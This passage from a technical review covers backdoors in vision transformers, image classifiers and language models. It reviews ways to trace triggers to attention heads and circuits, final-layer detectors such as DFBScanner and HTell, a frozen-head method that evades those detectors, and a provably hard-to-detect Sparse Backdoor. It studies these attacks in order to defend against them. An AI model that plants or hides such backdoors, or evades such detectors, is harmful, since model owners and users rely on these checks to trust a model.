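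The tests covered 33 poisoned vision transformers, seven kinds of trigger and three image datasets. On average, the edit reduced the attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 2.1% to 64.7%, but stayed below clean accuracy, probably partly because the triggers distort the images. The attack success rate fell below 5% in every case except when the trigger was a faint picture blended over CIFAR-100 images, where the backdoor survived.

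This is strong evidence that most of these backdoors depended on one direction. It doesn't locate them in particular attention heads, because the edit changed the embedding layer and every later layer that adds to the state. The edit is also not a practical defence by itself, since finding the direction required the trigger.

To see where the model uses the trigger, Karayalçin and colleagues added the direction to clean images at one layer at a time. When they changed only the classification token, the attack success rate usually rose sharply over two or three layers. The same trigger gave similar results across datasets and poisoning rates. For SSBA, a nearly invisible trigger that varies from image to image, the rise began at layer 5 or 6 of 12.

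Subtle triggers reached the classification token earlier than fixed patterns did. The researchers suggest that a subtle trigger makes small changes that the model can detect in each image patch separately, while a fixed pattern requires different detectors at different positions. In two other types of vision transformer, with a small fixed patch as the trigger, changing only the state used for classification worked just in the last few layers, while changing all positions worked from the start, probably because doing so resembles adding the trigger to the image. These tests show where information about the trigger becomes usable for classification, which may not be where poisoning changed the weights most.

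### Whether adversarial examples use the backdoor

The researchers also used this direction to examine how input-time attacks interact with a backdoor. Earlier studies had found that adversarial changes to clean images often made poisoned models predict the backdoor's target class. The CIFAR-10 results largely agreed, but the effect was weaker on CIFAR-100. There, fewer than 1% of the altered images received the target label with two fixed patterns, and the share reached only about 5% with a small patch or subtle warping.

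When adversarial changes produced the target label in models with certain subtle triggers, they moved the state along the backdoor direction in the middle layers. In models with the visible patch, they moved it in a similar direction only in the final layers, where the model might represent all images classified as the target similarly. An input-time attack limited to small pixel changes can evidently imitate some subtle triggers more easily than a visible one.

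The result was clearer when the input-time attack started from images that already contained the trigger. About 20% to 50% of these images returned to their original class, and the adversarial changes strongly opposed the backdoor direction in the later layers, even when the image ended up in some other class. An input-time attack can therefore counteract a planted backdoor, although the attacker here had access to the model's weights.

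### Tracing backdoors in language models

Researchers have replaced the outputs of particular attention heads in language models, or disabled the heads, to test whether they cause a backdoor. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) averaged each head's output over inputs with the trigger. They then replaced the head's output on a clean input with this average and measured how much more likely the backdoor's answer became. They ranked the heads by this effect and disabled the highest-ranked ones on inputs with the trigger.

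The experiments covered three backdoors in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have roughly 1,000 attention heads each. One backdoor made the model label world news as sport, one made it refuse every request, and one made it answer harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates.

| Model and backdoor | None disabled | 8 disabled | 16 disabled | 32 disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, news label | 100% | 95.16% | 29.03% | 9.68% |
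| Llama-2, fixed refusal | 100% | 99.22% | 98.44% | 69.53% |
| Llama-2, harmful answers | 75.78% | 11.72% | 7.81% | 3.52% |
| Qwen2.5, news label | 91.94% | 85.48% | 59.68% | 30.65% |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100% | 87.50% | 82.42% | 90.62% |
| Qwen2.5, harmful answers | 78.91% | 77.34% | 66.80% | 54.30% |

According to the abstract, disabling about 3% of attention heads reduces attack success by over 90%, but this happened in only two of the six cases. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, a later version of the paper, repeats the claim.

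The figures for the fixed refusal may overstate how well disabling attention heads works against the backdoor, because they count an attack as successful only if the model gives the exact refusal it learned. The LessWrong post *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* describes a repeat of this experiment in which disabling 32 heads lowered the attack's success rate on Llama-2 to about 65%. When reworded refusals were also counted, the rate was about 99%. On Qwen2.5, disabling heads restored some good answers, but responses to ordinary requests began to get worse after only two heads were disabled. The post didn't retest the other backdoors, so it gives no evidence against the large drop for news labels in Llama-2.

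Yu, Zhou and colleagues had more success when they combined the average outputs of the top 32 attention heads into one "backdoor vector". Subtracting it from the state at a single layer cut the harmful-answer backdoor in Llama-2 from 75.78% to 0.39%. Vectors from randomly chosen attention heads had little effect. However, the same measurement problem applies. For the fixed refusal in Llama-2, subtraction lowered the original success rate by about 95%, but according to the LessWrong post it restored only 46% of the good answers the model would normally give. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 75% and 28%.

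*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reported a much larger effect from a single attention head. Disabling one in a critical layer of Qwen2.5-7B lowered attack success by 38.2% to 60.2%. The paper's defence adds known backdoors so that unknown ones gather with them, which may concentrate the backdoor more than ordinary poisoning does. It also disabled the head by replacing its attention weights with equal ones, while Yu, Zhou and colleagues set the head's output to zero.

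*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible search. It attaches an on-off switch to each unit being examined, which can be a weight, a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. Training adjusts the switches so that one part of the model reproduces the backdoor and the rest answers normally even when the trigger is present. In tests on language models with about eight billion weights, this method found a backdoor circuit covering 0.42% of the model. Disabling the circuit reduced attack success from 100% to 0.4% and preserved more than 99% of general performance.

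This is better evidence that a small part of a model can be essential to a backdoor. But the search was for the smallest set that worked, and another set might have worked too. A small circuit can also consist of components other than attention heads. *Analyzing and Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* identifies the early MLP modules, which process each position separately, together with the initial embeddings, as the most important parts of the backdoors it studied.

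Even when a few attention heads matter to an attack, the model may also use them for ordinary tasks. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights whose developers had planted harmless triggers during initial training. A three-word Latin phrase makes these models switch from English to French or German. The researchers replaced the effects of fake triggers with those of real ones and found that the models recognised the phrase within the first 7.5% to 25% of their layers.

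Lasnier and colleagues then compared the ten attention heads most important to each trigger with the ten most important to the output language in ordinary text. Three to six heads appeared in both groups, far more than expected by chance. The backdoor had therefore largely reused attention heads that already controlled language. Disabling the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French had become a default because the training data contained so much of it. An owner who disabled the attention heads behind the German trigger would also risk making the model worse at ordinary German.

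## Finding and removing an attack in the final layers

To trace a backdoor to particular attention heads, researchers usually start with inputs that contain the trigger, which a model's owner rarely has. A server in federated learning can compare updates from many clients, but someone who downloads a finished model has only the model itself. The final layer is a natural place to start looking because it is small and computes the score of every class.

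### What a backdoor leaves in the weights

The idea goes back to *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021), in which Fields and colleagues observed that final-layer weights were higher on average for a backdoor's target class than for other classes. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this might happen and why it doesn't always.

Let h be the features of a clean image and δ the change in those features when the attacker adds the trigger. For the model to choose the target class t by a margin Δ, it must satisfy the following condition for every other class j:

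(wₜ − wⱼ) · h + (wₜ − wⱼ) · δ + (bₜ − bⱼ) ≥ Δ

This extends the condition for the one-weight attack OneFlip to all the features. The first term is the target's lead on the clean image, and the other two must make up any shortfall. Suppose class j leads by 3 on the clean image, the margin is 1 and the constants are equal. If the trigger raises a single feature by 2, the target's weight on that feature must exceed class j's by 2. A backdoor that works on images from every class must meet such a condition for each of them, so the target's weights or constant may stand out.

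Training on poisoned data pushes the weights in this direction because each poisoned example adds a multiple of its features, h + δ, to the target's weights and raises the target's constant. The steps are largest early in training, when the model gives the target a low probability. The clean features h vary from image to image, but a fixed trigger tends to contribute a similar δ each time, so the trigger's share builds up.

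Yu, Fang and colleagues found that how the target class's parameters differed from those of other classes depended on the network and the trigger. In some CIFAR-10 models, the target class had clearly larger weights. In a ResNet-18 whose trigger was a faint picture blended into the image, it had the largest constant. In other models, only the spread of its weights was unusual. When a trigger barely changes the features, larger weights have little effect, and training may adjust the constant or a few individual weights instead.

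The detector DFBScanner calculates up to 62 measures for each class, including the average weight, the length of the weight vector, the constant added to the class's output, and the angle between the class's weights and those of other classes. It averages a selection of these into one score per class, then compares the pattern of scores with the average pattern in clean models. If the two differ too much, it flags the model and identifies the class with the highest score as the target. DFBScanner never runs the model, and with the best selection of measures it takes about a millisecond.

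### Detection rates and false alarms

On a test set of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, DFBScanner flagged 97.17% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean ones. The older test, which uses only the average weight, flagged 64.08% and 11.43%, respectively. It worked well on GoogleNet but failed on PreAct-ResNet-18, where it missed all 72 models in a separate test with differently shaped and placed patches.

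The abstract gives the 0.95% false alarm rate next to a count of more than 5,000 backdoored models. In the larger test, with 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, the detection rate was 97.22%, but the false alarm rate was 4.19%. At these rates, if a platform scanned every model its users uploaded and 10 of 10,000 contained backdoors, DFBScanner would find nearly all 10 but also flag about 419 clean models.

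DFBScanner did worst on two CIFAR-10 networks, detecting 80% of backdoors in VGG-16 and 66% in a six-layer convolutional network. Yu, Fang and colleagues suggest that the backdoors spread their changes over several fully connected layers, leaving less in the last one. On traffic signs, which have 43 classes instead of 10, DFBScanner detected 96.5% and 98.6% of backdoors in the same two designs, respectively.

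Direct weight edits were easier to find. DFBScanner flagged all 40 models altered by the Targeted Bit Trojan or a similar attack, and none of 20 clean ones. The tests did not include OneFlip, which alters the weights much less. Raising one weight by 0.75 changes the average of a class's 512 weights by only about 0.0015, although other measures might still reveal the change.

DFBScanner needs no images, but it does need other models. Yu, Fang and colleagues trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose its measures and thresholds. Calibrating it on a random half of the attacks lowered its detection rate on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 90.16% to 88.17%. They also tried comparing the models in a collection with one another instead of with known clean models. With three backdoored models for each combination of network and dataset, this method found 51 of 54 backdoors and raised no false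 alarms among 382 clean models. It looks for outliers, so it relies on most of the collection being clean.

### Feeding random features to the classification head

A related detector, HTell, tests how the classification head behaves instead of reading its weights. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) start from the same margin condition. They argue that no matter how training meets that condition, it tends to enlarge or distort the region of feature space that the model assigns to the target class, so random points should land in that region unusually often.

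HTell skips the feature extractor and feeds N random feature vectors straight into the classification head. For most networks, it then calculates each class's average probability:

rᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ pₙᵢ

where pₙᵢ is the probability of class i for vector n. If the largest average exceeds a threshold, HTell flags the model and names that class as the target. With ten classes, an even split would give each an average of 0.1. For one group of ten-class models, the researchers set the threshold at 0.179.

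The random vectors have to resemble the features the network normally produces. HTell first runs images of pure noise through the extractor to find the range of these features. If the features are never negative, it usually draws numbers evenly between 0 and 1. Otherwise, it draws them from a bell curve centred on zero. For EfficientNet, which needs the bell curve, using the even spread instead lowered the detection rate from 96.8% to 62.5%.

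In the main test, HTell flagged 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and 2.11% of 426 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. It was calibrated on 85 clean and 485 backdoored models, fewer than DFBScanner needed. An owner with a new type of network would still have to train some models for calibration, because the threshold depends on the network's design.

Some backdoors have no single target class. For example, an attacker might make the trigger move every image to the next class in the list, which affects all the classes and may produce no single peak. For these attacks, Yu, Yin and colleagues compared the whole pattern of averages with that of clean models. This variant flagged 693 of 700 backdoored models and 8 of 210 clean ones, but it could not identify the class to which the trigger moved each image.

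HTell also flagged 119 of 120 classifiers built on backdoored feature extractors, and none of 60 clean ones. This is surprising because in such attacks the attacker never touches the classification head, which the victim trains. Yu, Yin and colleagues think the altered features still distort the target's region. But the classifiers may have shared only a few extractors, so the threshold could reflect peculiarities of those extractors rather than a general sign of a backdoor.

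Largely the same group developed the two detectors and trained the models for both benchmarks. Most of those models classify small images, and the attacks in them were not designed to avoid detection in the final layer.

### Evading a check of the final layer

An attacker who expects such a check can train a clean model, freeze its classification head and then train the feature extractor on poisoned data. This can work because the margin condition depends on δ as well as on the weights. In the earlier example, if the extractor learns to raise the feature by 4 instead of 2, the target's weight needs to exceed class j's by only 1, a difference that a clean model might already have.

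Both detectors then missed nearly everything.

| Detector and images | Detection rate, frozen classification head | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Change in attack success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFBScanner, CIFAR-10 | 11.7% | −2.73 | −9.38 |
| DFBScanner, traffic signs | 2.5% | −2.25 | −7.92 |
| HTell, CIFAR-10 | 10.7% | −0.19 | +0.49 |
| HTell, traffic signs | 5.0% | −0.88 | +0.52 |

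On CIFAR-10, DFBScanner's false alarm rate was 6.06%, so it flagged backdoored models only slightly more often than clean ones. Yu, Fang and colleagues describe a real loss of accuracy and attack success when the attacker evades detection, but in the HTell experiments, which used the same method on a slightly different set of networks, the attacker lost almost nothing.

Yu, Yin and colleagues partly restored detection by feeding the random vectors into the model one block earlier, which raised HTell's detection rate to 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and 89.3% on traffic signs. But they don't report a false alarm rate for this version, and an attacker could presumably freeze the earlier block too.

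In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023), Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li compared the features of clean and triggered images at every layer. The difference tended to peak at one critical layer, which was not always the layer just before the fully connected ones, where earlier defences had looked. Their method uses clean images to find the critical layer and then checks suspicious inputs there.

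This is consistent with the DFBScanner results, because a target class can have unusual final-layer weights even when the features of clean and triggered images differ most at an earlier layer. But it means an owner who examines only the last features may miss triggered inputs that an earlier layer would reveal.

### Steering the backdoor into layers the owner will discard

*Trap and Replace* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence for model owners who must train on untrusted data but also have a small clean dataset. The owner trains the model in a way that encourages the backdoor to form in the last few layers, then throws those layers away.

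During the first stage, the owner trains on the untrusted data with an extra branch attached to the feature extractor. The branch tries to rebuild the original image from the features. Training minimises

classification loss + λ × reconstruction loss

where λ sets the weight of the second term. To rebuild the image, the extractor has to preserve ordinary visual detail, so it is harder for it to give a triggered car the features of an aeroplane. Nothing protects the classification head in this way, and it can still learn the easy link between the trigger and the target label. In the second stage, the owner removes the extra branch, freezes the extractor and trains a new classification head from random weights on the clean data.

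The defence greatly reduced attack success on all three image collections. The figures below are averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, nine on traffic signs and four on a 12-class subset of ImageNet.

| Images | Attack success rate, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.95% → 4.75% | 88.54% → 82.93% |
| Traffic signs | 97.94% → 1.41% | 96.38% → 95.23% |
| ImageNet subset | 96.21% → 6.21% | 74.50% → 72.03% |

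Both stages were necessary. For one nearly invisible trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.99% of the time when the owner replaced the classification head without having used the reconstruction branch, and 99.96% of the time when the owner used the branch but kept the old head. With both steps, the rate was 0.72%.

The classification head in these experiments had more than one layer. On CIFAR-10, it consisted of the last two convolutional layers and the fully connected layer. Wang and colleagues also tried dividing the 14-layer network at other points and tested each division against four attacks.

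| Layers replaced | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last 1 | 96.02–99.99% | 87.52–88.04% |
| Last 3 | 0.74–12.66% | 79.97–84.01% |
| Last 5 | 0.37–13.83% | 73.50–77.36% |

Replacing only the fully connected layer did almost nothing to remove the backdoor, even though training had included the reconstruction branch. The backdoor had therefore altered the features that entered the final layer. Replacing five layers removed it about as well as replacing three, but the clean dataset was too small to retrain five layers properly.

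The main drawback of this defence is that it needs trusted data. The owner needed clean images equal to 5% of the training set for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and 10% for the ImageNet subset. Using fewer images lowered accuracy but did not weaken the protection. With 250 clean CIFAR-10 images, the nearly invisible trigger succeeded only 0.77% of the time, but clean accuracy was 72.00%, down from 84.01% with 2,500 images. The defence also lowers accuracy when there is no attack, from 89.81% to 83.87% on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data.

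Wang and colleagues also tested the latent backdoor, which is meant to survive a new classification head. In one version, adding the reconstruction branch cut the attack's success rate from 90.62% to 4.56%. The attack normally requires control over training, which the owner has here, so it is unclear how it would arise in practice. Somebody who downloads a finished model cannot use the defence, because its first stage must happen while the extractor is being trained.

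### A backdoor that is provably hard to detect

Even in the fully connected layers, some changes may be impossible to find efficiently. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) uses ideas from cryptography to prove this for certain simple networks. One construction hides the backdoor from anyone who can only query the model. Another hides it from someone who can read every weight, but works only for networks with a single layer of random weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan et al., 2026) extends the second result to trained image classifiers with an attack called Sparse Backdoor, which changes only the fully connected layers.

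Their proof relies on a statistical problem called Sparse PCA. An observer receives t lists of d random numbers and has to decide which of two processes produced them. In the first process, every number is independent noise with variance 1. In the second, the noise varies slightly more along one secret direction v, which involves only k of the d positions:

N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

Here N is the normal distribution, I means independent noise of equal size in every position, and θ is the extra variance along v.

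Suppose each list has 512 numbers, the secret direction uses 22 of them and θ is 2. Someone who knew the direction could measure the variance along it and find 3 instead of 1. Someone who didn't know it could only look at separate positions or guess at combinations. The extra variance is spread over 22 positions, raising the variance at each by about 9% on average, but with 50 lists, chance alone will typically put the measured variance at any position off by about 20%. There are more than 10³⁸ ways to choose 22 positions out of 512, far too many to try.

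There are cleverer methods than trying every combination, but many researchers believe that no efficient method does much better than guessing when θ is small compared with k√(log d / t). This belief rests on a well-known but unproven conjecture about finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a large random network.

Choudhary and colleagues link this problem to backdoors by comparing a reference version of a trained model with a backdoored one. They add random noise to the weights of selected neurons in both versions. In the backdoored version, they also add random amounts of a secret sparse direction, which lets the trigger influence the label.

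Suppose that an efficient detector could tell these versions apart. Someone with a Sparse PCA problem could then scale the lists of numbers, add each list to the original weights of one neuron and give the resulting model to the detector. The model would be a reference version if the lists were pure noise and a backdoored version if they contained the secret direction. The detector's answer would therefore solve the Sparse PCA problem, which is supposed to be infeasible. The proof applies this argument to one layer at a time and adds up the detector's possible advantage over a fixed number of layers.

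### How far the proof reaches

The proof compares a backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original model, not with the original itself. Choudhary and colleagues justify this by showing that, under certain assumptions, small noise does not change the labels of inputs that the model classifies with a sufficient margin. In their tests, the noisy copies agreed with the originals on 97.17% to 99.97% of images. They argue that any sound detector must accept such a copy as clean, so it must also accept the backdoored model.

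A cautious platform could instead reject every model whose fully connected layers contain unexplained noise. It would also reject the harmless noisy copies, but honest suppliers have little reason to publish those. This would work only if the noise stood out from the normal irregularities of trained weights, and the theorem does not show whether it does.

The guarantee also says only that a detector's advantage over guessing must shrink towards zero as layers become wider. The proof gives no figure for a layer of any particular size, and the accuracy results suggest this omission matters. The last column below shows how often the trigger alone produced the target label in an unmodified model. All figures are averages over ten runs.

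| Images and network | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success rate | Trigger on an unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 80.2% → 74.1% | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% → 78.3% | 93.5% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Vision Transformer | 97.5% → 97.3% | 99.6% | 18.6% |
| House numbers, small network | 91.1% → 85.2% | 75.5% | 28.6% |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 94.3% → 85.2% | 80.4% | 0.9% |
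| House numbers, Vision Transformer | 96.9% → 95.5% | 95.5% | 0.4% |
| Traffic signs, small network | 88.7% → 80.8% | 75.0% | 11.6% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 94.4% → 87.4% | 60.8% | 2.8% |
| Traffic signs, Vision Transformer | 98.0% → 97.6% | 70.8% | 1.2% |

Choudhary and colleagues summarise the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 1.5 to 8.5 points, but across all nine cases it ranged from 0.2 to 9.1 points. The noisy reference copies lost at most 0.2 points. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the reference scored 86.8% and the backdoored model averaged 78.3%, so testing both on clean images would usually tell them apart. The theorem rules out such a test when the layers are wide enough, but these layers evidently are not. Clean accuracy probably falls because the features of clean images still overlap somewhat with the secret direction, so the backdoor disturbs their scores too.

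This test is less useful to a buyer who doesn't know the original model's accuracy, since the supplier could present 78% as normal. It would also work poorly on the Vision Transformers, whose accuracy barely changed. They are the most convincing examples of a well-hidden backdoor, although their attack success rate on traffic signs varied by about 24 points around its average.

The researchers also ran three existing detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, which all try to reconstruct the trigger. On average, the rates at which they flagged backdoored models and reference copies differed by only 12 percentage points. But two of these detectors are also weak against ordinary attacks. In the DFBScanner benchmark, Neural Cleanse found 45.33% of backdoors and FeatureRE found 43.67%, with false alarm rates of about 13%. Evading them is therefore much weaker evidence of undetectability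 than the proof, and it is little evidence that the attack would evade detectors that examine the final layer directly.

Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored models on clean images equal to 1% of the training set, with mixed results. After 20 passes through those images, the attack success rate for ResNet-18 on traffic signs fell from 60.8% to 21.9%. On CIFAR-10, the small network and the Vision Transformer still gave the attacker's label at least 99% of the time.

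Replacing the fully connected layers should work better than fine-tuning them. Sparse Backdoor leaves the feature extractor unchanged, so discarding all the fully connected layers and training new ones on clean data removes every weight that the attacker altered. The trigger would still change the features, but the results for unmodified models suggest that this would usually have little effect without the altered weights. The owner needs enough clean data to train the new layers but does not need to detect the backdoor first. However, replacing these layers would not remove a backdoor in the feature extractor, and an owner who cannot detect the attack cannot tell where the backdoor is.
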